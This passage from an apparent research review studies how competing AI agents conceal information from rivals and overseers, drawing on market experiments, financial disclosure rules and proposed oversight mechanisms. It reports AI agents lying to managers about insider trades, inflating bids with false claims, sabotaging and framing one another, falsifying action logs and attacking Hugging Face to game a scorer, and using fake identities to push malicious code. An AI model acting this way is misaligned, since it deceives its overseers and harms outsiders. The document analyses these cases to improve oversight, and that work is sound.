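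The rule would also reveal the asset's exact value to anyone who saw one of these orders. Self-play gave the model no reason to hide the value, because its copies already knew it and never learned to exploit a predictable trader. A rival that had learned this might easily take advantage of an agent trained through self-play.

#### What training rivals teach

Tran and Yu then trained the same small model against two scripted rivals in a simpler market where two firms set prices. One rival copied the model's last price. The other kept undercutting the model unless a price war stopped it.

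Agents trained against the copying rival and those trained against the undercutting rival both charged about twice their cost and earned roughly 50% more than competing firms when paired with copies of themselves. Tran and Yu then forced one agent to cut its price by 10%. Agents trained against the copying rival never reacted. Most of those trained against the undercutting rival matched the cut, and in four of nine training runs this made the cut unprofitable. Public price records would have looked nearly identical for both kinds of agents.

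None of the models learned on its own to respond to undercutting with a price war, although doing so would have been profitable. In each training run, the model tried it only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 responses to undercutting. When Tran and Yu forced a price war in one response out of ten and trained the model as if it had chosen that response itself, it learned to wage price wars.

If the same is true of concealment, agents will learn the methods they already tend to try. Language models readily leave information out of their messages, so training among exploitative rivals could probably strengthen this habit quickly. They may take much longer to learn to sometimes sell an asset they know is underpriced, as the insider in Huddart and colleagues' model does.

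#### One model that did respond

OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which Tran and Yu did not train, behaved differently in the pricing game. When a rival cut its price by 10%, GPT-5.2 matched the full cut, while a firm maximizing only its current profit would have matched about 37% of it. GPT-5.2's written plans included a rule to match price cuts.

Tran and Yu then recreated one of its high-price sessions with the same history and written plans, but told it that only the current period mattered. It matched 40% of the cut on average, close to what a firm with no wish to punish would do. So the response depended on future periods mattering. Only two of the eight original sessions, including this one, had reached cartel-like prices, and Tran and Yu tested the changed version only four times.

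#### What traders wrote about their rivals

Tran and Yu used a language model to check the traders' notes for attempts to infer a rival's orders or strategy. It found such attempts in 21% of Qwen3-8B's responses when the rival's orders were visible and in none when they were hidden. For GPT-5.4-nano, the figures were 7% and 4%. One Qwen3-8B note read, "The other trader has been buying, so I should align with their strategy."

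These figures are too low, because the model caught only 37% of the inferences that two people found when they labelled a sample of the notes. The true rates could be more than twice as high.

The traders acted on little of what they wrote. In a version of the experiment with a message channel, Qwen3-8B agents proposed acting together in about 80% of the messages that Tran and Yu counted, but they did not respond when one of them cheated. In pricing experiments, GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and did retaliate, while other models wrote about retaliation without carrying it out. Researchers can therefore use an agent's notes to decide what to test, but the notes are weak evidence of its strategy.

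### Bidders who learn from losing

In a market for services, an agent competes mainly through what it tells the client. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 scenarios in which two agents bid for a contract. Each agent had a private profile of its true abilities, costs and timelines. GPT-4o played both the client, which saw only the bids, and an auditor, which could compare the bids with the profiles. Ying and colleagues report that GPT-4o's judgements agreed closely with people's.

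One experiment tested six models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max. When the prompt did not mention deception, 84% to 94% of single bids contained at least one false claim, and the average bid contained more than three. Explicit permission to deceive raised the share of bids with false claims by only four to eight percentage points. Permission was therefore not the main cause, though the agents were instructed to win.

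More lying did not reliably win more contracts. When Kimi-K2 bid against Qwen3-Max over several rounds and could challenge its claims, the reported win rate fell from 80% with no mention of deception to 66% with permission to deceive. False claims rose from 3.1 to 4.2 per session.

Ying and colleagues then let agents review a bidding session, including the opponent's moves and the result, and rewrite their own instructions. They gave some agents no guidance on how to improve, and encouraged others either to be honest or to mislead. In the version that allowed deception, Qwen3-Max's win rate rose from 12% to 56% after one revision, and the model made more false claims. They conclude that competition drives agents towards deception, and that deceptive strategies transfer to new tasks better than honest ones.

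The agents changed their behaviour after losing, which habit alone would not explain. But the experiment does not show that deception caused all of the improvement, because an agent that has seen a competing bid can also write a better honest one. A single revision also does not show that deception is "evolutionarily stable", as Ying and colleagues call it. They would need to show that honest agents could not regain ground once most of their competitors were deceptive.

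The client in these scenarios also had no way to check a bidder's claims, whereas a real client could ask for references or withhold payment until the work was done. Because the false claims were aimed at the client choosing a supplier, the experiment provides little evidence about whether agents would hide their plans from rivals.

### Telling the three kinds of hiding apart

An agent might send the same guarded message because it was instructed to, out of habit, or in response to being exploited. Researchers have to change one possible cause at a time to tell them apart.

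| Kind of hiding | Comparison that can reveal it |
|---|---|
| Instructed | The same market with and without an instruction or permission to hide |
| Habitual | A market where rivals can use what the agent reveals and one where nobody can |
| Responsive | Two copies of one market, with a rival exploiting the agent in only one of them |

Ying and colleagues made the first comparison by varying permission to deceive. Galanis came close to making the second by varying the length of the market and whether the agent should care about later rounds. Neither study made the third comparison. Tran and Yu's paired test has the right structure for it, but they used it to study punishment.

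A researcher could adapt that test to the agent that must buy GPU hours. Halfway through the month, the researcher would split the market into two copies. In the first, a rival would buy just ahead of the agent's expected purchases. In the second, the rival would also see the agent's purchases but could not trade. If the agent's later purchases became harder to predict only in the first copy, the agent would be hiding its intentions in response to exploitation. The researcher would also need to test an agent told to be unpredictable, to check that the measurement could detect hiding.

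Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent's orders may vary even when it isn't trying to be unpredictable. The experiment therefore has to measure the difference between the two copies. An agent might also change its purchases simply because the rival had made GPU hours more expensive. A third copy, with the same price increase but no rival, could account for this ordinary reaction to price.

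Finance theory also gives a more exact test. In Huddart and colleagues' two-round model, an insider whose orders become public should trade in the wrong direction a quarter of the time in the first round, while an insider whose orders stay private never should. A researcher could give language-model agents the same private information under both rules and count how often they start by selling an underpriced asset. If an agent never did so under disclosure, other traders could easily infer its information from its orders. If it did so equally often under both rules, it would lose money needlessly when its orders stayed private.

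### Small models, old models and what may carry over

Results that depend on a model's limited ability are the least likely to last. GPT-5.4-nano adjusted to the amount of noise only when it reasoned before answering. In Galanis's medium markets, success rose from 69% to 100% between the January and April models. The newest models in both experiments date from April 2026, and developers have since released stronger ones, which may also solve the very hard markets. Such models would be better at reading rivals, and those rivals would have more reason to hide their intentions.

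The evidence is less clear on whether stronger models also hide more. Galanis's analysis of messages appears to cover only the January models. Among these, more capable agents wrote somewhat longer private messages but were no more likely to withhold information or lie. The odd openness in rounds 3, 6 and 9 looks like a planning mistake, so a better planner might keep its secret for as long as the secret had value.

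Tran and Yu trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models, and their counts come from only a few training runs. Some of the trained models copied any price that appeared in the prompt, which a larger model might not do. Two of their findings depend less on model size. Agents with different strategies can produce the same prices and profits, and a model cannot learn from a tactic it never tries. A stronger model would probably try more tactics, including ways of hiding that nobody had asked it to use.

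## Experiments and incidents: when agents conceal from their overseers

An agent that hides its plans from rivals can still be open with its owner. The owner of the agent buying GPU hours could read its private notes, for example, while rivals saw only its purchases. But rivalry could make the agent less open with its owner in three ways:

- Leaks: if its reports might reach rivals, the agent has a reason to leave things out of them.
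- Misconduct: if the agent can beat its rivals only by doing something the owner forbids, it may do it and then cover it up.
- Habit: if training against rivals rewards guarded messages, the agent may come to write guarded messages to everyone.

Most of the evidence concerns misconduct. Agents that break a rule usually hide it, but researchers know much less about whether competition makes them break rules.

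### Reports that could reach rivals

Suppose the GPU agent reports its full plan to the client, and there is a 10% chance that a rival will see the report. In the opening example, a rival who guessed the agent's need early cost the client $15,000, so a full report would cost the client $1,500 on average. An agent scored on the price it pays would do better to leave the plan out of its report. The client might approve, since it bears the loss, but a regulator probably would not, because it may need the plan to judge whether the agent is manipulating the market.

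Brunnermeier and Pedersen pointed out that human traders already face this problem with their lenders, and Di Maggio's research on brokers suggests that such fears are reasonable.

None of the experiments on AI agents described here tests for this effect. A researcher could test for it by running two copies of the same market, as Tran and Yu did, and telling the agent in one copy that its rival will receive its reports. If the agent's reports became vaguer only in that copy, the prospect of a leak would be the cause.

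### Why breaking a rule and hiding it go together

Suppose the client forbids the agent to use confidential tips, and the agent receives one worth $200. The client would fine the agent $1,000 for using it, but would discover a false report only 10% of the time. If the agent uses the tip and admits it, it loses $800. If it uses the tip and lies, it gains $100 on average. So an agent that cares only about this payoff will either obey the rule or break it and lie.

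Rivals can make it expensive for an agent to obey the rule. With these figures, breaking the rule pays if the chance of discovery is below 20%. If obeying would also lose the agent $100 of business to rivals who use such tips, breaking the rule pays if the chance is below 30%.

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023). It put GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in charge of a simulated company's share portfolio. Schneier's *AI Decides to Engage in Insider Trading* (2023) describes three sources of pressure on the agent. A manager wrote that the company was doing badly and needed a better quarter, the agent searched for promising low- or medium-risk trades and found none, and a colleague predicted a general downturn. The agent then received an inside tip that could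 bring a large profit from another employee, who made clear that management would not approve of using it.

GPT-4 often bought the shares anyway. In its reports to its manager, it consistently hid the real reason for the trade, although nobody had told it to lie. As controls, Scheurer and his co-authors varied the instructions, the pressure and the apparent risk of being caught, and also tested the model without the private notes in which it reasoned.

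The company in this experiment was in trouble, but the agent and any rivals could not observe each other. The experiment therefore shows that an agent may hide misconduct from its overseer, but not that competition would lead to the misconduct.

### The same tip, given to teams

*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with seven newer downloadable models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families. Some agents worked alone, while others worked in teams of three, in which one agent gathered information, another recommended a strategy, and a third made the trade and reported to the manager. The public advice was to hold the shares, but the agents also had secret news of a merger. No prompt told them to use or hide the news.

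Onyame and colleagues combined four sets of instructions, from ethical to ruthless, with five kinds of pressure, and ran each combination 100 times per model. This produced 14,000 runs with single agents and another 14,000 with teams. After each false report, the manager asked directly whether the agent had known about the merger.

| | Single agents | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the secret news | 35.4% | 68.2% |
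| Of those, hid it in the report | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Of those, still hid it when asked directly | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Did all three, as a share of all runs | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Teams deceived the manager twice as often as agents working alone, almost entirely because they made the forbidden trade twice as often. Once an agent had traded, it was about equally likely to lie whether it worked alone or in a team. This fits the calculation above, in which admitting the trade was never worthwhile.

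Single agents obeyed more often when detection seemed likely, making the trade in 22% of runs, compared with 45% when it seemed unlikely. In both cases, nearly nine in ten of those that traded hid the reason. Teams were much less sensitive to the risk, trading in 62% of runs when detection seemed likely and 68% when it seemed unlikely.

The difference between teams and single agents was largest when the company's survival was at stake. In those runs, teams made the trade 96% of the time, compared with 42% for single agents. Ethical instructions worked much better on single agents than on teams. Across all five kinds of pressure, 7% of single agents with those instructions lied to the end, compared with 37% of teams.

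Onyame and colleagues conclude that coordination amplifies deception. Part of the effect may come from how they divided the agents' work. The first agent's role included passing on private market signals as well as public ones, so the second agent received the tip from the first as part of its normal work.

The teams also had no competitors. Onyame and colleagues varied the threat to the company, the risk of detection and whether the agent had earlier refused to misbehave, but not whether rivals were using similar tips. A threat to the company's survival may affect agents in much the same way as fierce competition, but that is a guess.

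Another language model judged the reports. A person checked 700 runs and agreed with every verdict, so errors in judging probably matter less than the choice of models. All seven models tested are much weaker than today's leading models, which may be more honest or better at concealment.

#### Training the lying away

Onyame and colleagues then tried to make the models more honest without showing them any examples of insider trading. They first trained the models on general examples of honest behaviour, such as admitting to an earlier lie.

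In a second stage, which they call PACT, each model wrote its own answers to new prompts. Training then shifted its probabilities for each next word towards those of an honesty-trained model from the same family, usually a smaller one. The penalty for each word was

Σ p × log(p / q)

where p is the probability that the model in training gives to a possible next word, q is the probability that the honest model gives to it, and the sum covers all possible words. Suppose the next word will begin either an admission or an evasion. If the model in training gives the evasion an 80% chance and the honest model gives it 10%, the penalty is 1.36. If training brings the 80% down to 20%, the penalty drops to 0.04. Because the model writes its own answers, it gets this correction at the points where it would have started to evade.

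| Lied to the end, as a share of all runs | Before training | After honest examples | After PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agents | 31% | 16% | 6% |
| Teams | 62% | 30% | 15% |
| Teams, company's survival at stake | 87% | 51% | 28% |

The honest examples worked largely by making the forbidden trade less common. It fell from 35% to 24% of runs for single agents and from 68% to 37% for teams. Of those that still made the trade, about two-thirds of single agents and four-fifths of teams lied to the end, down from about nine in ten.

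PACT lowered the models' scores by at most 3.2 percentage points on any of three standard tests of general ability. But it did not always improve on the first stage. In one set of tests, teams built from the smallest Llama model, which believed that detection was likely, made the forbidden trade in 15% of runs after the honest examples and 20% after PACT.

An owner could not rely on this training under the strongest pressure, since more than a quarter of teams still lied to the end when the company's survival was at stake. Onyame and colleagues also did not test whether the improvement would last through further training that rewarded profit.

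### Agents with conflicting orders

An experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) comes closer to real rivalry. Three copies of the same Claude model had to rewrite a shared program, each in a different programming language, and at most one could succeed. The copies did not know about one another at first.

The agents came to treat each other's work as hostile interference. *When AI Agents Clash* reports that they cut off one another's access to computing resources, released self-replicating scripts, and wrote scripts to frame other agents for system errors. According to VentureBeat's *Three Claude agents given conflicting orders sabotaged each other*, the agents did not tell users what they had done.

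The framing scripts are the clearest sign here that conflict between agents can mislead an overseer. They may have been meant to harm a rival, but they would also deceive whoever investigated the errors. The misconduct in this case did grow out of conflict between agents, but one agent had reasoned that sabotage was necessary to prevent a larger outage, so it may not have thought it was breaking a rule.

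It is harder to say whether rivalry caused the agents' silence afterwards. Agents working alone may also fail to mention damage they cause, so a fair comparison would need agents with the same access but no conflict. In several cases, the agents stopped fighting once they discovered that the others were only following different orders. In most of the market models, by contrast, agents that learn more about their rivals' goals can exploit that knowledge.

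### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It meant to keep the agents offline and separate from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then joined a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The three researchers work for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts, including the agents' reasoning.

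Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete honestly. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The agents found a way to get the answers by cheating, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had not reached honestly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about this scorer.

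#### What the agents hid, and from whom

At least a fifth of the agents whose transcripts Wijk and colleagues studied showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified entries, though all the ones the researchers found were obvious, small-scale tests. The agents gained nothing from this attempted deception, because OpenAI's scorer checked only the answer and did not read the record.

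The agents also often reasoned about getting past automated security checks at both companies. But they reasoned about avoiding detection by people "very rarely and weakly", and the clearest examples were aimed at Hugging Face. For instance, one agent gave a malicious file an innocent-sounding description.

Wijk and colleagues found that none of the agents alerted a human to what was going on, although between three and six considered it. Some decided that reporting was not part of their task, and others saw no way to do it. Their silence left their overseers uninformed, but it is not clearly concealment, because the agents might have said just as little if they had had nothing to hide.

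But OpenAI's staff had seen some warning signs. In late May, one team noticed an agent using an earlier version of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders traced an alert on 27 June to the agents' board, and that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI had not applied its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning to these tests. It later found that its current monitors would have raised an alert more than a day before the breach. So the attack went undetected mainly because of gaps in oversight, much less because the agents hid it well.

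#### Cooperation, not competition

Competition explains little of what the agents did. As far as the published accounts show, one agent's success took nothing away from another's. Agents shared their discoveries freely, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. They sometimes interfered with each other, mostly by accident.

One agent did consider keeping a method off the message board until it had finished using it. It worried about a "swarm and service patch". Wijk and colleagues are not sure exactly what it meant, but it was apparently worried that heavy use by other agents would lead someone to fix the weakness. If so, it thought of keeping the method from its peers in case people found out, whereas the GPU agent might keep something from its owner in case rivals hear of it.

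Peers also gave agents a reason to continue. One agent wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then went ahead anyway, citing the impossible task and "peers doing it". A few others saw what was happening and refused to take part. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The group may therefore have attracted agents that were already misbehaving as well as encouraging others to join in.

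Wijk and colleagues had only six days at OpenAI and far more transcript text than they could read, so they relied heavily on agents to search it. Those agents were built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. The researchers warn that the agents made mistakes and might have misled them, so worse attempts to deceive people could have gone unnoticed.

### Fake identities in a British test

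The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar experience in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in which agents had open internet access and AISI had switched off some of the developers' safety filters. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

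In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

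This deception mainly targeted an outsider whose job was to check the project's code, rather than the staff running the test. It also involved GitHub, which confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service. Unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, this agent clearly set out to deceive a person. But AISI cannot be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test.

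Again, competition does not seem to have been the cause. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents reused accounts it had left behind. AISI explains the behaviour as an attempt to complete the task. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the agent think it could not succeed within the rules. This mistake cannot be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had the instructions they needed.

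In both incidents, agents hid things because they expected someone to stop them or give them a lower score, and they treated other agents as helpers. A market could add another reason for misconduct, because an agent that obeys the rules might lose to one that breaks them. These incidents can't show how strong that reason would be.

### Do habits of hiding carry over?

A direct test of whether concealment becomes a habit would train an agent to hide its intentions from rivals, then check whether it also became less open with its owner. None of the studies described here does this, so the case for habit rests on other behaviour that models learned in one setting and then showed in others.

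The closest example comes from Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI agents run competing businesses. Anderson reports that Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared in Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic trained without either, so the comparison can't show which kind of training was responsible. If Anthropic is right, training intended partly to protect the models from hostile agents also made them treat customers badly by refusing refunds. This does not imply that the models would deceive their owners.

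Cooperation seems to have spread in a similar way. OpenAI trains some models to work with other agents through an approved channel. During training, it found rare cases in which agents without access to that channel communicated by other means. OpenAI believes this behaviour began as a generalisation from the approved teamwork, but it inferred this afterwards and did not report an experiment that removed the teamwork training.

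Honesty can also spread from one task to another. Onyame and colleagues used honest examples that had nothing to do with trading, yet these halved the rate of persistent lying in the trading test. Models can therefore keep treating an audience the same way in a new situation. Ying and colleagues found that deceptive bidding strategies transferred to new tasks even better than honest ones, but their agents were still writing to clients.

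These results make it plausible that hiding from rivals becomes a general habit, but they don't show that it does. A model might instead learn to hide only from rivals, as people can bluff at poker and still be honest with their families. To find out, a researcher could train two copies of a model in the same market, one against rivals that exploit what it reveals and one against rivals that cannot. Both would then report to an owner on an unrelated task, with nothing to gain from hiding. If the first copy left more out of its report, it would have learned a general habit of hiding.

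Anderson suggests another way that hiding information from competitors could also hide it from the overseer. If a developer rewards each agent in a group for its own contribution, an agent might disguise its work in the shared records so that others could not claim credit for it. An overseer that relied on the same records would also lose track of who had done what. This is an argument about how future training might go wrong, and no one has observed the behavior.

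#### When the overseer penalises what it reads

Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning can make that reasoning less revealing, because training then favours reasoning that avoids the penalty even if the model's behaviour stays the same. The insider in Huddart and colleagues' trading model similarly adds noise to its orders when it has to publish them, which makes them less informative to anyone who would use them against it.

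The comparison between the insider and a model fails in two ways. The insider adds noise as soon as others can read its orders, but overseers can read a model's reasoning without changing it if training never rewards or penalises its content. Adding noise also costs the insider money, while a model may lose little by leaving an incriminating sentence out of its reasoning.

The third difference matters most to an overseer. Traders in the finance model know how much noise to expect and can allow for it, but an overseer doesn't know how much to expect in an AI's reasoning. The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to falsify records of their actions but showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues used that reasoning to work out why the agents had acted, but might have learned much less from the transcripts if training had penalised such reasoning.

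## Confidential reporting: letting overseers see what rivals cannot

Financial regulators already collect records that a trader's rivals never see, such as Korajczyk and Murphy's record of Canadian orders. A regulator can use trade-level records to reconstruct what a trader did, but not why. Records of exchange orders also miss private deals, which include most deals for computing time. Regulators therefore also require large investors to report their holdings.

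### Who learns about a short position

A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back more cheaply before returning them. Under EU rules, an investor must tell the national regulator when its short position reaches 0.1% of a company's shares, but must publish the position under its own name only at 0.5%. BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, calls this a two-tier transparency system.

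The UK had a similar system until 13 July 2026. It has kept private reports, which start at 0.2% according to the client briefing *New UK short selling rules* (2026), but has ended publication by name. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) now adds up the reported positions in each company and publishes one anonymous total two working days later. The FCA's *Changes to the UK Short Selling Regime* (2026) reports that some respondents objected that companies would no longer know which short sellers to talk to. The FCA replied that legislation had settled the matter.

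The United States has chosen a design like the new British one but has not yet implemented it. Investment managers would report large short positions confidentially to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which would publish only totals, as Proskauer's *SEC Again Extends Short Sale and Securities Lending Rules Compliance Deadlines* describes. The SEC adopted the rule in October 2023. Industry groups challenged it, and in August 2025 an appeals court sent it back to the SEC. The latest delay moves the compliance date to 2028, according to Morgan Lewis' *Short Sale Reporting on Form SHO Compliance Date Further Extended to 2028* (2025).

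American regulators also receive confidential reports from hedge funds and other private funds through Form PF. The SEC's *Form PF; Reporting Requirements for All Filers and Large Hedge Fund Advisers* (2026) delays 2024 changes to the form until July 2027. The SEC has also proposed raising the filing threshold for advisers from $150 million to $1 billion in private fund assets, and the threshold for the fuller reports required of large hedge fund advisers from $1.5 billion to $10 billion. Morgan Lewis' *SEC and CFTC Propose Amendments to Form PF to Reduce Reporting Burdens* (2026) cites the SEC's estimate that almost two-thirds of those large advisers would no longer have to do some of this reporting, while regulators would still get quarterly data on more than 80% of reported hedge fund assets.

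A size threshold probably suits hedge funds better than AI agents. Thousands of small accounts may run the same model and trade alike, and none of them would be large enough to have to report.

#### What an anonymous total gives away

An anonymous total hides individual positions only if it combines several of them. The FCA has to publish a total even when just one investor has reported, and the total is then that investor's exact position, without the name. When two investors have reported, each can subtract its own position and learn the other's. One respondent asked the FCA to round the totals to one decimal place so that rivals could not identify investors from frequent small changes, but the FCA kept its original design.

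The British change could also leave the regulator with less information. Under the old rule, a short seller could short 0.4% of a company's shares and tell only the FCA. Now every position large enough to report also adds to the public total. A short seller who wants to stay out of that total has to keep the position below 0.2%, where the FCA can't see it either.

### Stopping just below the threshold

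Some short sellers deliberately avoid publication. *Flying under the radar* (Jank, Roling and Smajlbegovic, 2021) uses private reports to BaFin to show that positions pile up just below the level at which investors must publish them. An earlier version of the paper (Jank, Roling and Smajlbegovic, 2016) covers German shares from November 2012 to March 2015, when investors had to report positions privately at 0.2% and publish them at 0.5%. In that sample, 79% of the days on which an investor had a reported position fell below the publication threshold.

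An investor who dislikes publicity should hesitate when it approaches 0.5% for the first time. One that has already published a position in the same company has much less reason to. Jank and colleagues therefore looked separately at positions that were at their highest level so far:

| Size of position | Chance that it increases | Average time at this size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30–0.39% | 42% | 21 trading days |
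| 0.40–0.49% | 34% | 26 trading days |
| 0.50–0.59% | 51% | 17 trading days |

Positions that had once been larger showed no such pause below the threshold. Without the rule, the chance of an increase in a position just below 0.5% might have been about 47%, midway between the chances for slightly smaller and slightly larger positions. If so, the rule stopped more than a quarter of the increases that would otherwise have happened.

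The best predictor of whether an investor would cross the threshold was whether it had published a short position before; the company's characteristics mattered much less. *Short selling below the radar* (Jank, Roling and Smajlbegovic, 2017), a summary for Germany's central bank, concludes that investors tend to decide as a matter of principle, not case by case. This resembles the habitual hiding of some language-model agents, except that the investors who avoided publishing had something worth hiding, since they earned more on their short positions than those who published. The 2021 paper concludes that they were protecting profitable strategies from competitors who might reverse-engineer them. It found no evidence that they feared higher borrowing fees or a short squeeze, in which a rising price forces short sellers to buy.

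Their secrecy made prices less accurate. When at least one investor had stopped just below the threshold and never crossed it, the company's shares later returned 1.0% to 1.4% a month less than standard models predicted. Jank and colleagues infer that the shares had been too expensive because well-informed investors had stopped selling them. The pattern did not appear when positions peaked one or two steps above or below that level, or in the stuck positions before they reached 0.4%. If well-informed investors had simply picked shares that were about to fall, it should have appeared in those cases too.

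The investors who avoided publication still reported to BaFin, which is encouraging for proposals to give overseers more information than rivals. But the data contain no positions below 0.2%, so they cannot show whether other investors stayed below that level to avoid reporting to the regulator. The FCA can use its own reports to test the explanation further. If investors were avoiding publication by name, UK positions should no longer cluster just below 0.5% after the British change.

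### Holdings kept secret with permission

A regulator can also let traders request secrecy and decide case by case. American investment managers with at least $100 million in listed shares must publish their holdings within 45 days of the end of each quarter. They can ask the SEC to keep some holdings private for longer, usually up to a year. They must explain how publishing each holding would reveal their strategy and harm them. The holdings stay off the public list while the SEC decides. If it refuses, the manager has six business days to publish them.

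*Uncovering Hedge Fund Skill from the Portfolio Holdings They Hide* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2013) uses the original lists of holdings from 1999 to 2007 and the later filings that revealed what managers had left out. Hedge funds made up about 30% of the institutions but 56% of the confidential filings. When a hedge fund asked for secrecy, it hid on average about a third of its portfolio by value.

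Over the following year, the hidden holdings outperformed the funds' published ones by 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Funds took almost three times as long to build the hidden holdings. When a refusal forced a fund to reveal holdings within 180 days, the price of those shares rose by about 1% on average. Prices did not move significantly when funds revealed holdings voluntarily after a similar delay. So the forced disclosures gave rivals information that prices did not yet reflect, as the funds had said they would.

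The SEC refused about 17% of the requests, but Agarwal and colleagues found that refused requests generally delayed disclosure for about as long as the others. In August 2007, for example, the hedge fund manager D. E. Shaw filed a blank list, arguing that copycats could mimic its strategies or trade ahead of it. The SEC refused the request in October, and the firm then revealed 3,991 positions worth $79 billion, about eleven weeks after the blank filing.

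Secret holdings can also mislead people who take the public list to be complete. In August 1997 the share price of the bank Wells Fargo fell 5.8% in an hour because Warren Buffett's company had reported its well-known 8% stake in a confidential filing and left it off its public list. The SEC tightened its rules the next year. A note on the public list that it was incomplete might have prevented the confusion.

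### Sealed plans, delayed logs and proofs for an AI agent

Unlike a short seller, the agent that must buy 200,000 GPU hours can't stop just below a threshold. But if a trading platform named every buyer who passed 50,000 hours in a month, the agent could avoid being named by splitting its purchases across five accounts. The platform would therefore have to count all accounts acting for one client together. Publishing only an anonymous total would do little to hide the agent's need, which might be most of the total in a market this thin.

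The firm that runs the agent could instead ask it for a **sealed plan** before its first purchase. The plan would state the amount needed, the deadline, the highest acceptable price and the rule for choosing each purchase. The firm would read the plan at once, but the platform would receive only a digital fingerprint of the file, which would reveal any later change, as in the BlockAuction design.

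A rival could sometimes work out the plan from its fingerprint by guessing. If the plan were a standard form with 1,000 possible amounts and 30 possible deadlines, the rival could calculate all 30,000 fingerprints almost instantly and see which one matched. Adding a long random number to the file before taking the fingerprint prevents this.

If the agent draws its random numbers in advance and seals them with the plan, the firm can still check randomised purchases by recalculating what each one should have been. This works best if a simple program applies the rule and the language model only sets the rule's limits, because a language model may not make the same choice twice. Tran and Yu found this when they ran identical copies. If circumstances change, the agent can seal an amendment with its reasons before acting on it.

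A **delayed log** records what the agent does, including its messages and reasoning. The platform, not the agent, should write the log, and each entry should contain a fingerprint of the previous one, so that deleting an entry breaks the chain. The firm could read entries immediately and a regulator could request them, but everyone else would have to wait. If the agent bought 10,000 hours a day and the platform published entries after only five working days, rivals would learn the plan early enough to cost the client $15,000, as in the opening example. The delay should therefore last at least until the agent has finished buying, and longer if it will use the same method next month.

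A **proof of compliance** reveals the least. Zero-knowledge proofs are cryptographic methods for showing that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing the data. The agent could prove that its purchases totalled no more than the authorised amount and that none broke the price ceiling, without disclosing either limit. The proof is only as good as the data, so sellers would have to sign receipts and the agent would have to show that it had left none out. If the agent issued daily proofs that it was still below its limit and stopped when it finished buying, rivals could infer that it was done.

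| | The firm sees | A regulator sees | Rivals see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed plan | The plan, before the first purchase | A fingerprint, and the plan on request | A fingerprint at most, until the need has passed |
| Delayed log | Each entry as it happens | Any entry on request | Entries after the need has passed, if ever |
| Proof of compliance | The purchases and the proof | That the stated rule held | The same, if the firm publishes the proof |

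None of these methods can reveal a motive that the agent never wrote down, and a proof covers only rules that somebody thought to state. The sealed plan seems the most useful for the firm, because a false plan would soon conflict with the agent's purchases. It also avoids the detours that Kulkarni and colleagues' robot had to make to inform a friend but not an enemy. The log adds information that the plan cannot contain, such as a tip that arrived halfway through the month.

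In a market with few agents, confidential reports have another advantage over public ones, because they let a regulator see individual orders without showing cartel members which of them has cheated.

### Leaks, and overseers with interests of their own

Each additional reader makes a leak more likely. If each reader has a 2% chance of leaking the plan to a rival, the client loses an average of $300 with one reader and about $1,440 with five. A regulator that usually needs to know only that a plan exists should therefore hold the fingerprint and ask for the plan when it has a reason to see it.

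When fewer people can read the reports, though, fewer people can check how each reader uses them, and an overseer may have interests other than keeping the market honest. The firm that runs the GPU agent might also buy for the client's competitors, and a platform might run agents of its own. In both cases, the people who read the reports should be separate from those who trade, and the log should record who opened each entry.

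Regulators have interests too. In 2019 BaFin temporarily banned investors from opening or increasing short positions in Wirecard, a German payments company, saying that volatile prices threatened the wider market. BloombergQuint's *Activist Short-Sellers Are Wary of Germany. Here’s Why* reported that short sellers who alleged wrongdoing expected the authorities to pursue them instead of the company. Wirecard collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2020. Investors also had to report their short positions privately to BaFin, so a short seller with good evidence of fraud had reason to worry about what BaFin would do with the report, even if no rival saw it.

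Sending reports to a second overseer with different interests would guard against this, but it would raise the risk of a leak. The firm and one independent reader are probably enough for one month's purchase of computing time, while an agent that could move a whole market would justify more readers.

### When a claim of secrecy hides misconduct

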